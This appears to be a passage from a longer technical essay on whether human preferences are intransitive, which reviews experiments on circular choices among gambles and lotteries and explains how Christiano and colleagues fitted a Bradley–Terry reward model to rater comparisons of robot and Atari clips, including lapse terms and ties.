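The two properties are therefore separate, though not completely independent. Someone who always identifies the easier target must be transitive, because the true chances of success are numbers and have an order. But a rater who scores hopper clips only by how fast the leg moves could be perfectly transitive and consistently wrong about the hopping. So a low rate of circular triads is no evidence that raters are judging what the engineer asked them to.

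The experiment is weaker evidence of circular perception than Shepard's. Observers were predicting their own performance from symbols, not comparing two things they saw. The researchers also went round the ring in only one direction, always moving the second target of each pair. If the procedure tended to leave the moving target too far out, it would push every observer's results outwards. Dzhafarov and Perry guarded against that kind of problem by going in both directions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that observers followed a lexicographic semiorder, a rule in which people consider a second attribute only when the options are too similar on the first to decide between them.

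### When strict circularity can occur

Fixed values of one attribute always have an order, so they cannot produce a strict cycle by themselves. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's result that when people overlook differences below a threshold on a single attribute, only indifference becomes intransitive. With two attributes, strict cycles appear unless the two thresholds, weighted by the importance of each attribute, are equal.

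No rule of priority is needed for this. Suppose a rater adds up the advantages they notice in two attributes, but overlooks any difference smaller than 3 in the first:

| Item | First attribute | Second attribute | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rater misses B's advantage of 2 over A on the first attribute and prefers A because it is better by 1 on the second. The rater prefers B to C for the same reason. But the rater notices C's advantage of 4 over A on the first attribute, which outweighs A's advantage of 2 on the second, and so prefers C to A. A rater who noticed every difference would have ranked them C, B, A.

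An item's appearance can also change with the item beside it. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, in which people see three stimuli whose apparent depth runs in a loop, each seeming to be in front of the next. Three fixed depths cannot form such a loop, so the display has to induce it through context or a trade-off between dimensions.

Shepard's tones are the clearest perceptual example of circular judgements, but they require an attribute that wraps round and a stimulus built to hide the cue that would otherwise put the tones in order. Raters are unlikely to find that combination in clips of a hopping robot, but in almost every pair they will see several attributes at once, including distance, height and whether the robot looks about to fall.

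## Are human preferences ever intransitive?

People who compare items on several attributes at once can follow a sensible rule and still go round in a circle. Tversky imagines an employer who chooses between job applicants by intelligence and experience. Intelligence matters more, but the test scores are unreliable, so the employer ignores small differences in them and decides by experience instead. Suppose a small difference is one of 10 points or less:

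| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 20 |

A and B differ by only 10 points in intelligence, so the employer picks A, who has more experience. The employer picks B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 20 points, so the employer picks C, who is more intelligent.

This is a lexicographic semiorder, the kind of rule that Zhang and colleagues suspected their observers of using. The name refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The hopper instructions also describe this kind of rule.

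Anyone who really chose this way would have a majority cycle. Researchers have argued for half a century about whether people do, largely because they disagree about what counts as an error.

### Five gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to bring out such a cycle. Each one offers a chance of a prize and otherwise pays nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
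| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences between the discs and pick the larger prize, but to pick the better odds when the discs clearly differed.

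He first showed 18 Harvard undergraduates the four neighbouring pairs, and A with E, three times each. He kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but usually chose E over A. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass this screening about 16% of the time, so if all 18 had guessed, about three would have passed.

The eight students then came once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs, 20 times each in total. The table shows how often one of them chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column:

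| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| B | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C | | | 80% | 60% |
| D | | | | 85% |

This student usually chose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had majority cycles, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level for five of them. In an interview, one student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. The student was then asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, and answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

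The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the same screening test with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 students passed. When he doubled the steps in probability, which made them harder to ignore, only 6 passed. When he cut the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10, which made the larger prize less tempting, 8 passed. Guessing would lead between five and six students to pass, so only the original spacing gave clearly more cycles than chance.

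In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in ability each one ignored, and designed new applicants to match. The students' answers formed loops in 30.7% of triads. Probabilities fitted under weak stochastic transitivity predicted loops in 19.9% of triads, and those fitted under the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

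However, the instructions told the students that ability would matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to telling them to use a lexicographic semiorder. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can follow this rule without noticing the loops than that they would choose it unprompted.

### Rankings that change

The adviser from the first section always picked the nearest of three meeting places. The adviser's ranking of the places changed with the day, so the choices formed a cycle in which each place was preferred to the next two-thirds of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a student's ranking of gambles could change from one trial to the next in the same way.

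In their mixture model, the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The rankings can vary in any way, but they still limit the proportions. Every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The share of rankings that do both is at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, so P(xz) cannot be smaller than that. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

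$$P(xy) + P(yz) - P(xz) \le 1$$

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Changing rankings can therefore produce a majority cycle in which each option beats the next two-thirds of the time, but not one in which each option beats the next more often than that. For a rater who applied the hopper rule exactly and produced the same loop every time, the left side would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

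With up to five items and no ties, proportions that satisfy this inequality for every triad could always have come from some mixture of rankings. The proportions for the student in the table violate it for six triads, including A, C and E, where 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15.

The violations are small, though. Any ranking must break at least one of the five links in the loop from A to B, C, D, E and back to A, so under a mixture of rankings, choices can agree with the links at most 80% of the time on average. This student's choices agreed 82% of the time, with a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so a mixture could easily have produced them by chance. The full test by Regenwetter and colleagues gives a p-value of 0.34 for this student and rejects the mixture model for only one of the eight students.

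Tversky's own test was also flawed, because weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities and the usual chi-square distribution does not apply to tests of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found a significant violation in only one of the eight students. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that more accurate methods now find significant violations in three. They also describe a Bayesian analysis that found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six students and against the triangle inequality for three. The number of students found to be intransitive therefore ranges from one to six, depending on the test.

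Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Most of the studies provided only answers pooled across participants. Twelve data sets fell outside the limits of the mixture model, and four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

These pooled results are weak evidence about individuals. If a tenth of participants always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the rest split evenly on every pair, participants overall would make each of those choices 55% of the time, well under the two-thirds limit. The results could have come from a population of transitive people, or from one that includes a minority with real cycles.

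The researchers also repeated the gamble experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged three sets of five gambles, with 20 answers per pair. Only 2 of the 54 tests rejected the mixture model, no more than the two or three that chance would produce. But both rejections came from the same student, and both were significant at the 1% level. Chance would produce two such results from one person in fewer than 1% of experiments like this, so that student's choices probably departed from the model.

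### Answers that slip

A second adviser in the same paper picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. There is no majority cycle, but no mixture of rankings could produce these proportions, because the adviser would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that this is the adviser whose rationality is in doubt.

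*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) uses the same three proportions to argue the opposite. Someone who always holds the order A-B-C, but answers wrongly 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third, would produce exactly these proportions. The mixture model does not allow for such errors, because it assumes every answer reflects the person's true ranking at that moment.

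The triangle inequality can also hold when a person's preferences are circular most of the time. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse preferences another third of the time, and ranks A above B above C the rest of the time. They will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and A over C equally often, which looks like a mild but consistent preference.

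Birnbaum tries to separate slips from changes of mind by asking about each pair twice in a short session. His true-and-error model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, so any reversal within it is an error. Each pair can have its own error rate, and errors are independent. If the error rate is $e$, the two answers conflict with probability

$$2e(1-e),$$

so reversals on 18% of repeats imply an error rate of 10%.

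The model then uses the answers to all three pairs, each given twice, to estimate how often the true preferences form a loop. Repeated loops are strong evidence of a true loop because errors rarely produce them. Someone whose true order is A-B-C and who has a 10% error rate will give the same loop twice in one session only about 0.7% of the time.

*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) applied this method to 1,405 people's judgements of Tversky's gambles. The estimated share of people with truly intransitive preferences among A, C and E was 5% when the probabilities were shown as numbers, and 1% when the prizes were also 100 times as large. It was about 6% when people saw only pie charts, and between 1% and 2% when the pie charts had numbers on them. The researchers suspect that a few people saw two similar charts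 as equal.

They also doubt that these people used a lexicographic semiorder, which would ignore any attribute on which two gambles are equal. In one pair, the riskier gamble paid $7.25 or $1.25 and the safer one paid $4.25 or $3.25, each with a 5% chance of the larger prize. Most people chose the safer gamble. When both chances rose to 95%, most switched to the riskier one, although the chances were still equal. Of the 37 people in that experiment who met a screening rule like Tversky's, 26 made this switch both times.

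### Lotteries designed to cycle

The strongest evidence for cycles comes from a different set of lotteries. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based theirs on a mathematical paradox in which each of three lotteries will probably pay more than the next. Each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure £10 | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
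| Likely £15 | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Long shot | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

The likely £15 pays more than the sure £10 two times in three, the sure £10 pays more than the long shot two times in three, and the long shot pays more than the likely £15 five times in nine. Someone who always chose the option more likely to pay more in each pair would therefore have intransitive preferences.

Most of the cycles went the other way. People chose the sure £10 over the likely £15 in 71.5% of cases, the long shot over the sure £10 in 64.5%, and the likely £15 over the long shot in 73%. These pooled proportions break the triangle inequality, because 0.645 + 0.715 − 0.27 = 1.09, which is above the limit of 1.

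In the experiment, 100 students judged every pair twice, in ten sets of lotteries like this and one control set. Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the answers to a triad formed loops, hardly more than the 25% that coin tosses would give. But students repeated their answers, including loops, more often than chance would predict. They gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these were loops. Coin tosses would have given about 125 matching cases, including 31 loops.

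In the set above, 59% of the answers to a triad formed loops, which is hard to explain with transitive preferences. People with transitive rankings who make independent errors will produce loops at most half the time, even if their rankings vary, as long as nobody errs more than half the time on any pair. A person with a fixed order can reach this limit by never erring on two of the pairs and guessing on the third.

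A rate of 59% among 100 people is not decisively above 50%, and it was the highest of ten. But the researchers had already noticed this set in a pilot, where 19 of 27 people produced loops. In the main experiment, 31 people gave the same three answers both times, and 26 of those 31 repeated a loop.

Butler and Pogrebna also asked people to rank all three lotteries at once. Any ranking that puts the sure £10 first must put it above the long shot. So if people drew from the same mixture of rankings for both tasks, they would choose the sure £10 over the long shot at least as often as they ranked it first. They ranked it first 48.5% of the time but chose it over the long shot only 35.5% of the time. This counts against a fixed mixture, although seeing a third lottery might have changed what people wanted.

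As with Tversky's gambles, a small change in the options made a large difference. When the researchers swapped the lowest prizes of the two risky lotteries and raised the £27 prize to £30, the number of loops fell from 119 in 200 to 42.

Birnbaum reports a reanalysis of these data with the true-and-error model, in which loops made up an estimated 29% or so of the true preference patterns. The evidence for loops was significant in four of the 11 sets. In the set above, the more common loop alone made up an estimated 51% of the patterns.

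### Sixty answers per pair

If 29% of preference patterns are loops, a few people might always have circular preferences, or many people might occasionally have them. To find out which, Birnbaum gave four of the sets to 24 students, who judged each pair twice in each of 30 short sessions. He left out two students whose answers were close to random.

Seven of the other 22 students had significantly intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Intransitive patterns made up about 14% of all true patterns, and the most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22. Only one student seems to have had intransitive preferences almost all the time, in an estimated 95% of cases. Another almost always gave the same intransitive pattern for two of the four sets, and an equally stable transitive order for the other two.

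A third student began with mostly transitive answers, then gave the same intransitive cycle for all four sets in each of the last eight sessions. An analyst who looked only at the totals would have missed this cycle, because over the whole experiment the student's proportions satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets and weak stochastic transitivity in three.

The true-and-error model failed significantly for 3 of the 22 students, including the one who changed late in the experiment. If people change their minds within a session, the model counts those changes as errors. But students reversed their answers on 13.5% of repeats within a session and 18.1% between sessions, which suggests that preferences usually last for a while. Such persistence is a problem for the test by Regenwetter and colleagues, which treats each answer as an independent draw from a fixed mixture.

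The loop that accounted for an estimated 51% of patterns with the sure £10, the likely £15 and the long shot accounted for only 2% here, although the amounts were the same apart from the currency. Birnbaum had different participants and tied the prizes of both lotteries to the colour of one marble, so that people could compare them outcome by outcome. Either difference could have mattered, but such a large drop shows that the loop depends on the setting as well as the three lotteries.

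### Fast choices

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to distinguish preferences from noise. They assume that a person's momentary preference for x over y, $V$, varies around an average strength $v$. The person chooses x when $V$ is positive and y when it is negative, and answers faster the further $V$ is from zero. The noise, $V - v$, averages zero, but its distribution can have any shape and can differ from pair to pair.

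Under these assumptions, the answers given within some time limit are the ones for which $V$ was stronger than some level $s$. Suppose choices of x are at least as common as choices of y within every possible time limit. Then $V$ is above $s$ at least as often as it is below $-s$, whatever the value of $s$, and the average strength cannot be negative:

$$v = \int_0^\infty \big[P(V > s) - P(V < -s)\big]\,ds \ge 0$$

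The person therefore either prefers x on average or is indifferent. If they choose x strictly more often within some time limit, the preference is strict. When the same test shows that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, transitive preferences with this kind of noise cannot explain the choices.

The adviser example shows why response speed matters. Suppose the nearest place each day is next door, the second is one minute away and the third is two. A is one minute closer than B on two days, and B is two minutes closer than A on the third day. The adviser picks A more often, but the average difference in distance is zero. The choices of B should be faster because the difference is larger, so the method finds no preference for A over B, and no cycle. But if the adviser answered equally quickly every day, the method would find a cycle where none existed.

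Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first run a rougher check on two existing data sets of choices between lotteries. They call a choice fast if a person's average time for that pair is below the person's median. People are usually slow when they are nearly indifferent, so noise should rarely produce cycles of only fast choices. In one data set, 21% of possible cycles were majority cycles, and 54% of those contained only fast choices. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%. Strong rankings that change could also produce fast choices, so this check is only suggestive. They conclude from the stricter test that a substantial share of the violations reflect intransitive preferences.

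One common kind of cycle ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize. A lexicographic semiorder could produce this cycle too, but only if people compared prizes before odds.

### Circular choices without ignored differences

People do not have to ignore anything to choose in a circle. Tversky also proposed an additive difference model, in which a person compares two items one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. The person chooses x over y when

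$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of an item on attribute $i$, and $\phi_i$ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. Suppose a rater counts the square of any difference in distance, because large differences stand out, but counts differences in height as they are:

| Clip | Distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

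A beats B because its advantage in height (1.5) outweighs B's advantage in distance (1). B beats C by the same amounts. But C beats A because its advantage in distance (4) outweighs A's advantage in height (3).

Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this model is guaranteed to be transitive only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, meaning that doubling a difference doubles its effect. With two attributes, the functions can curve, but they must be the same apart from the attributes' units. When every function is linear, comparing attribute by attribute gives the same choices as scoring each item separately.

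Ranyard and colleagues used Tversky's data and four replications to compare a simplified additive difference model with a threshold model that includes a probabilistic version of the lexicographic semiorder. For two-thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting model predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity and fitted well. For about a fifth of all participants, an additive difference model that allowed intransitive choices did clearly better than the threshold model.

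Ignored differences are therefore unlikely to explain all the cycles. In both models, a person compares attributes in one stable way and their answers vary by chance. The researchers fitted the models to choice proportions, so Birnbaum's objection to using totals applies here too. The proportions could be misleading if a person changed rankings or began choosing in a cycle halfway through. Some participants had also been selected because they made intransitive choices in a screening, so these shares may be too high for people in general.

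### How common stable cycles are

The methods disagree partly because they explain varying answers in different ways. The next table applies four of them to the two advisers.

| Method | Why answers vary | Adviser with 90%, 90% and 70% | Adviser who picks the nearest place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Errors around a fixed preference | Transitive | Intransitive |
| Triangle inequality | Rankings change, with no errors | Intransitive | Transitive |
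| True-and-error model | Errors within sessions, and changes between them | Can be transitive | Transitive, if each ranking lasts a whole session |
| Response times | Noise that averages zero, with faster answers for stronger preferences | No cycle | No cycle, if closer decisions take longer |

Some people seem to have stable circular preferences, at least for a while. The best evidence comes from those of Birnbaum's students who made the same circular choices in session after session. Neither independent errors nor a ranking that changed between answers would produce this repetition.

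A minority of people have intransitive preferences, and the size of that minority depends on the options. With Tversky's gambles and no screening of participants, true-and-error estimates range from about 1% to 6% of people, and one student in 18 stood out as intransitive in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues. With lotteries designed to produce cycles, about a third of Birnbaum's students had cyclic preferences at some point, but only one in 22 had them nearly all the time.

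In these experiments, an option that is better on one attribute is worse on the other, so no option is plainly better overall. Neighbouring options also differ by amounts that people may treat as small. Moderate changes to the spacing or the prizes removed many of the cycles, and printing the probabilities on the pie charts seems to have removed some as well.

Clips of a hopping robot meet some of these conditions. The robot can travel farther in one clip and hop higher in the other, and raters don't see either measurement as a number. But these experiments used gambles and applicants, so they don't show how often raters' preferences between clips will form cycles. Tversky also thought people would be more likely to score each item as a whole if they saw the items one at a time, and to compare attribute by attribute if they saw the attributes one at a time. Clips that play side by side don't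 clearly fit either case.

The hopper contractors also had a lexicographic rule in their instructions, so the low rates of intransitivity among people who chose freely may not apply to them. For raters who follow that rule, the number of cycles depends mainly on how often neighbouring clips roughly tie on distance while the clips at either end do not, and on how often the clip that travels further has the lower centre.

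## How comparisons of trajectory segments become a reward

The hopper contractors chose between clips, but the algorithm that trains the robot needs a number for every step the robot takes. Christiano and colleagues got these numbers by fitting a reward model to the choices, and most later work on robots has kept this method. An agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would be too expensive for people to judge in full, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the reward model scored the rest.

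### From choices to rewards

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of trajectory segments from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person as clips.
3. A supervised learning algorithm fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

Robot clips last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. Atari clips last 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. The researchers found that raters needed a while just to understand a very short clip, but that judging time for longer clips grew in proportion to their length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

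The contractors picked the clip in which "better things happen", or answered "tie" or "can't tell".

The reward model is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and action at one step and returns a number, $\hat r$. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers over its steps. If $\Delta$ is the score of clip 1 minus the score of clip 2, the predicted probability that a rater picks clip 1 is

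$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the summed reward as each clip's score. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not Thurstone's dispersion. If two 30-step clips average rewards of 0.10 and 0.05 per step, their scores are 3.0 and 1.5, and the model predicts that raters will pick the first over the second 82% of the time.

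To fit the network, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the rater's actual answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

If the rater picks clip 1, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. A tie sets both to one half, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the rater picks clip 1 and 1.70 if the rater picks clip 2.

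One answer doesn't show which of the 30 steps made a clip better, so the network has to learn that from answers about many clips that share similar steps.

Comparisons also do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. In Thurstone's law, the rater's inconsistency sets the unit of the scale, and this rescaling discards that unit. An error that shrinks every reward in the same proportion therefore does not affect the agent, but one that shrinks large differences more than small ones does, because it changes their relative size.

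In most experiments the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show raters, drawing ten times as many as they needed and keeping those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The researchers call this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Pairs chosen by this method may well include close calls and confusing clips, on which raters are likely to be least consistent.

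### Five premises in the formula

The formula and the loss rest on five premises, three of which have a counterpart in Thurstone's Cases:

| Premise | Where it enters | Counterpart in Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Each clip has one value | A clip has the same score whatever it is compared with | The scale value, in every Case |
| A clip's value is the sum over its steps | $\sum \hat r$ | None, because judges assess each item as a whole |
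| Noise depends only on the difference in value | The same curve, $\sigma(\Delta)$, for every pair | Case V, with a logistic curve instead of a normal one |
| Raters are interchangeable | One $\hat r$ for all raters | Case II, where a group replaces one person's repeats |
| The engineer can drop incomparable pairs | "Can't tell" answers never reach the loss | None, because Thurstone made judges choose |

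The Atari instructions supported the first premise by telling contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation. That is hard when two clips start in different places, as they almost always did. A hopper already moving fast when the clip begins will cover more ground than one starting from rest, whatever either does next. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, note that segments from different stages of a task can be hard to compare directly.

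Summing over steps suits the agent's training algorithm, which maximises a sum of rewards. It also assumes that raters don't care when in the clip something happens. Some of the instructions fit a sum quite well. In the Reacher task, where a robot arm should keep its tip near a target, contractors were told that staying near for a while and then far is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A reward of minus the squared distance has this property. If the tip spends half the clip at 0 cm and half at 10 cm, the reward averages −50 per step, while staying at 5 cm gives −25. But people don't always judge clips by such a sum, as the next section explains.

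The third premise implies that raters should pick the better clip more often when clips are longer. If one behaviour earns 0.05 more reward per step than another, the gap is 1 after 20 steps and 3 after 60, so the share of raters who pick the better clip should rise from 73% to 95%. This assumes that noise does not grow with clip length. If each step also added independent noise, the share would rise to only about 86% under Case V.

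As in Case V, the formula makes hard-to-judge clips look closer in value than they are. This may have happened with the Atari game Qbert, because Christiano and colleagues describe its short clips as potentially confusing and difficult to evaluate.

The database stores two clips and an answer, but not who gave it. In Thurstone's Case II every judge compares every pair, but the contractors signed up for time slots and saw whatever the agent was doing at the time. Suppose the contractor on the early shift sees clumsy hopping and cares most about height, while the one on the late shift sees skilled hopping and cares most about distance. The reward model could then learn that height matters for clumsy hopping and distance for skilled hopping, although neither contractor believes this.

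Dropping the incomparable pairs can do harm when they aren't a random sample, as in the Pendulum task. The instructions told raters to expect many "can't tell" answers when the pendulum was off the side of the screen, and to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one they couldn't see. The reward model could therefore learn that being off screen is worse than being upright, but it would have few answers, if any, to show whether it is better or worse than having fallen.

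Ties are a milder problem. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, even if the contractor just couldn't notice a small difference. But if a contractor ties A with B and B with C, then picks C over A, the best-fitting scores put B 0.76 above A and C 0.76 above B, so the fit still recovers the order. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative as long as they were not too common.

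### The random-answer term

The plain formula implies that errors disappear as the gap between two clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a term for the 10% lapse rate mentioned earlier, which changes the predicted probability to

$$P = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

The 0.05 is each clip's half of the random answers.

The table shows the effect of fitting the plain formula if raters do lapse this often. The inferred gap is the natural logarithm of the odds in the second column.

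| True gap | Raters who pick the better clip | Gap inferred without the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 2.94 |
| 16 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

Odds of 95 to 5 are 19 to 1, so the inferred gap cannot exceed ln 19, or about 2.94, however large the true gap is.

The errors do not change which clip wins. Answering at random 10% of the time is the same as giving the wrong answer on 5% of questions. More generally, if a rater reverses each answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the observed share $P'$ is related to the error-free share $P$ by

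$$P' - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $P'$ is on the same side of 50% as $P$ but closer to it, so the clip that would have been favored without errors is still more likely to be chosen. At one half the answers carry no information, and above it they reverse the order.

This guarantee covers clips that raters compare directly. The fit can still misorder two clips that are compared only through other clips, because lapses shrink one large gap more than several smaller gaps that add up to it. Suppose A is truly 4 above a baseline clip, and raters compare the two directly. B is truly 3.5 above the baseline, but raters compare it only with a clip halfway between B and the baseline, which they also compare with the baseline. A model fitted without the random-answer term estimates A's gap as 2.65 and B's two gaps of 1.75 as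 1.49 each, or 2.99 together, so it scores B above A.

The term also limits the influence of a single careless click. Suppose the model scores clip A 8 points above clip B and a rater picks B. The loss for that answer is 8.0 without the term and 3.0 with it, and 3.0 is the most that any answer can add to the loss when the term is included. The fitting algorithm adjusts the scores according to how quickly the loss falls as the gap shrinks. For this answer, the rate is 1.00 per point without the term and 0.006 with it, so the click has almost no effect on the scores. At a gap of 1 point, where a rater could quite plausibly choose B, the rates are 0.73 without the term and 0.61 with it.

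The drawback is that an answer may be surprising because the reward model, rather than the rater, is mistaken. If the model has wrongly scored segment A far above segment B, the random-answer term slows its learning from raters who keep picking B.

Assuming too high a lapse rate distorts the scale in the opposite direction. If raters never lapse and the true gap is 2, they pick the better clip 88% of the time, and fitting a model that assumes 10% random answers gives a gap of 2.49. At a true gap of 3, they pick it 95.3% of the time. The formula allows at most 95%, so no finite gap fits, and only the other constraints on the network stop the estimated gap from growing. Wichmann and Hill's simulations, described earlier, showed that a fixed ceiling has to be within about one percentage point of the true one. Christiano and colleagues did not test their 95% ceiling separately, since none of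 their six ablations, which each removed one component, removed the random-answer term.

### Whether order is enough

Some researchers argue that shrunken distances matter little. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses needs to order them correctly, so rescaling the rewards does no harm if it keeps that order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a language model on a correctly ordered reward raises its true reward, under a standard objective that also keeps the model close to its starting point.

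An agent that adds up and averages rewards also depends on their size, so it may improve without reaching the best available result. Suppose one way of hopping always produces a clip worth 3 more than a baseline clip. Another produces a clip worth 8 more half the time and the baseline clip the other half, so it is better on average, by 4 to 3. If raters compare each clip with the baseline and the engineer ignores a 10% lapse rate, the fitted values are 2.28 and 2.94 instead of 3 and 8. The second way of hopping then averages only 1.47, so the agent will learn the first. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that the relative size of rewards matters for learning the robot tasks.

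### Results and their limits

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games for which a true reward existed. They hid this reward from the agent and used it to measure performance. For comparison, they trained agents on synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. In the shorter conference version, the researchers add that small changes in the relative scale of the rewards might also explain the improvement.

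Human labels on these tasks ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. At the lower end, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. On the Ant task, with its four-legged robot, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot standing upright.

The Atari games needed more labels and gave more mixed results. With 5,500 human labels, agents usually did as well as or slightly worse than with the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as with 3,300 synthetic labels (40% fewer). The researchers suggest three reasons: mistakes by contractors, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling, which could concentrate the labels on a few kinds of situation. The experiment cannot separate their effects. With human labels,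 the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, however, human labels led to better play than the true reward did, because contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

Comparing human and synthetic labels therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rater error. The program that produced the synthetic labels made no mistakes, but it also judged only by the true reward, whereas people sometimes rewarded useful behaviour that earned no points. Each human result also comes from a single run, while each synthetic curve averages five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games, so some of the gaps could be due to differences between runs.

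Some of the human labels came from the researchers rather than from non-experts. One researcher labelled two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because of time constraints. The researchers also labelled the behaviours that had no existing reward, including a hopper's backflips, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The backflip shows that comparisons can teach a behaviour that is hard to write as a formula, but it is not evidence about raters who don't know the system.

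The ablations show that labelling has to continue during training. When the reward model learned only from early clips, it captured just part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which made for very long rallies. On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips.

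### What current practice keeps

Robotics researchers still use the 2017 formula with few changes. *PrefO2O* (2026) sums the predicted reward over each segment and applies the Bradley–Terry model, with a separate label for indifference. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sums rewards and applies Bradley–Terry, and it counts a tie as half a vote for each segment. The 2017 network scored one step at a time, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls that architecture standard. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human rater with a model that can interpret images, but one of the two reward models it fits to that model's answers is still Bradley–Terry.

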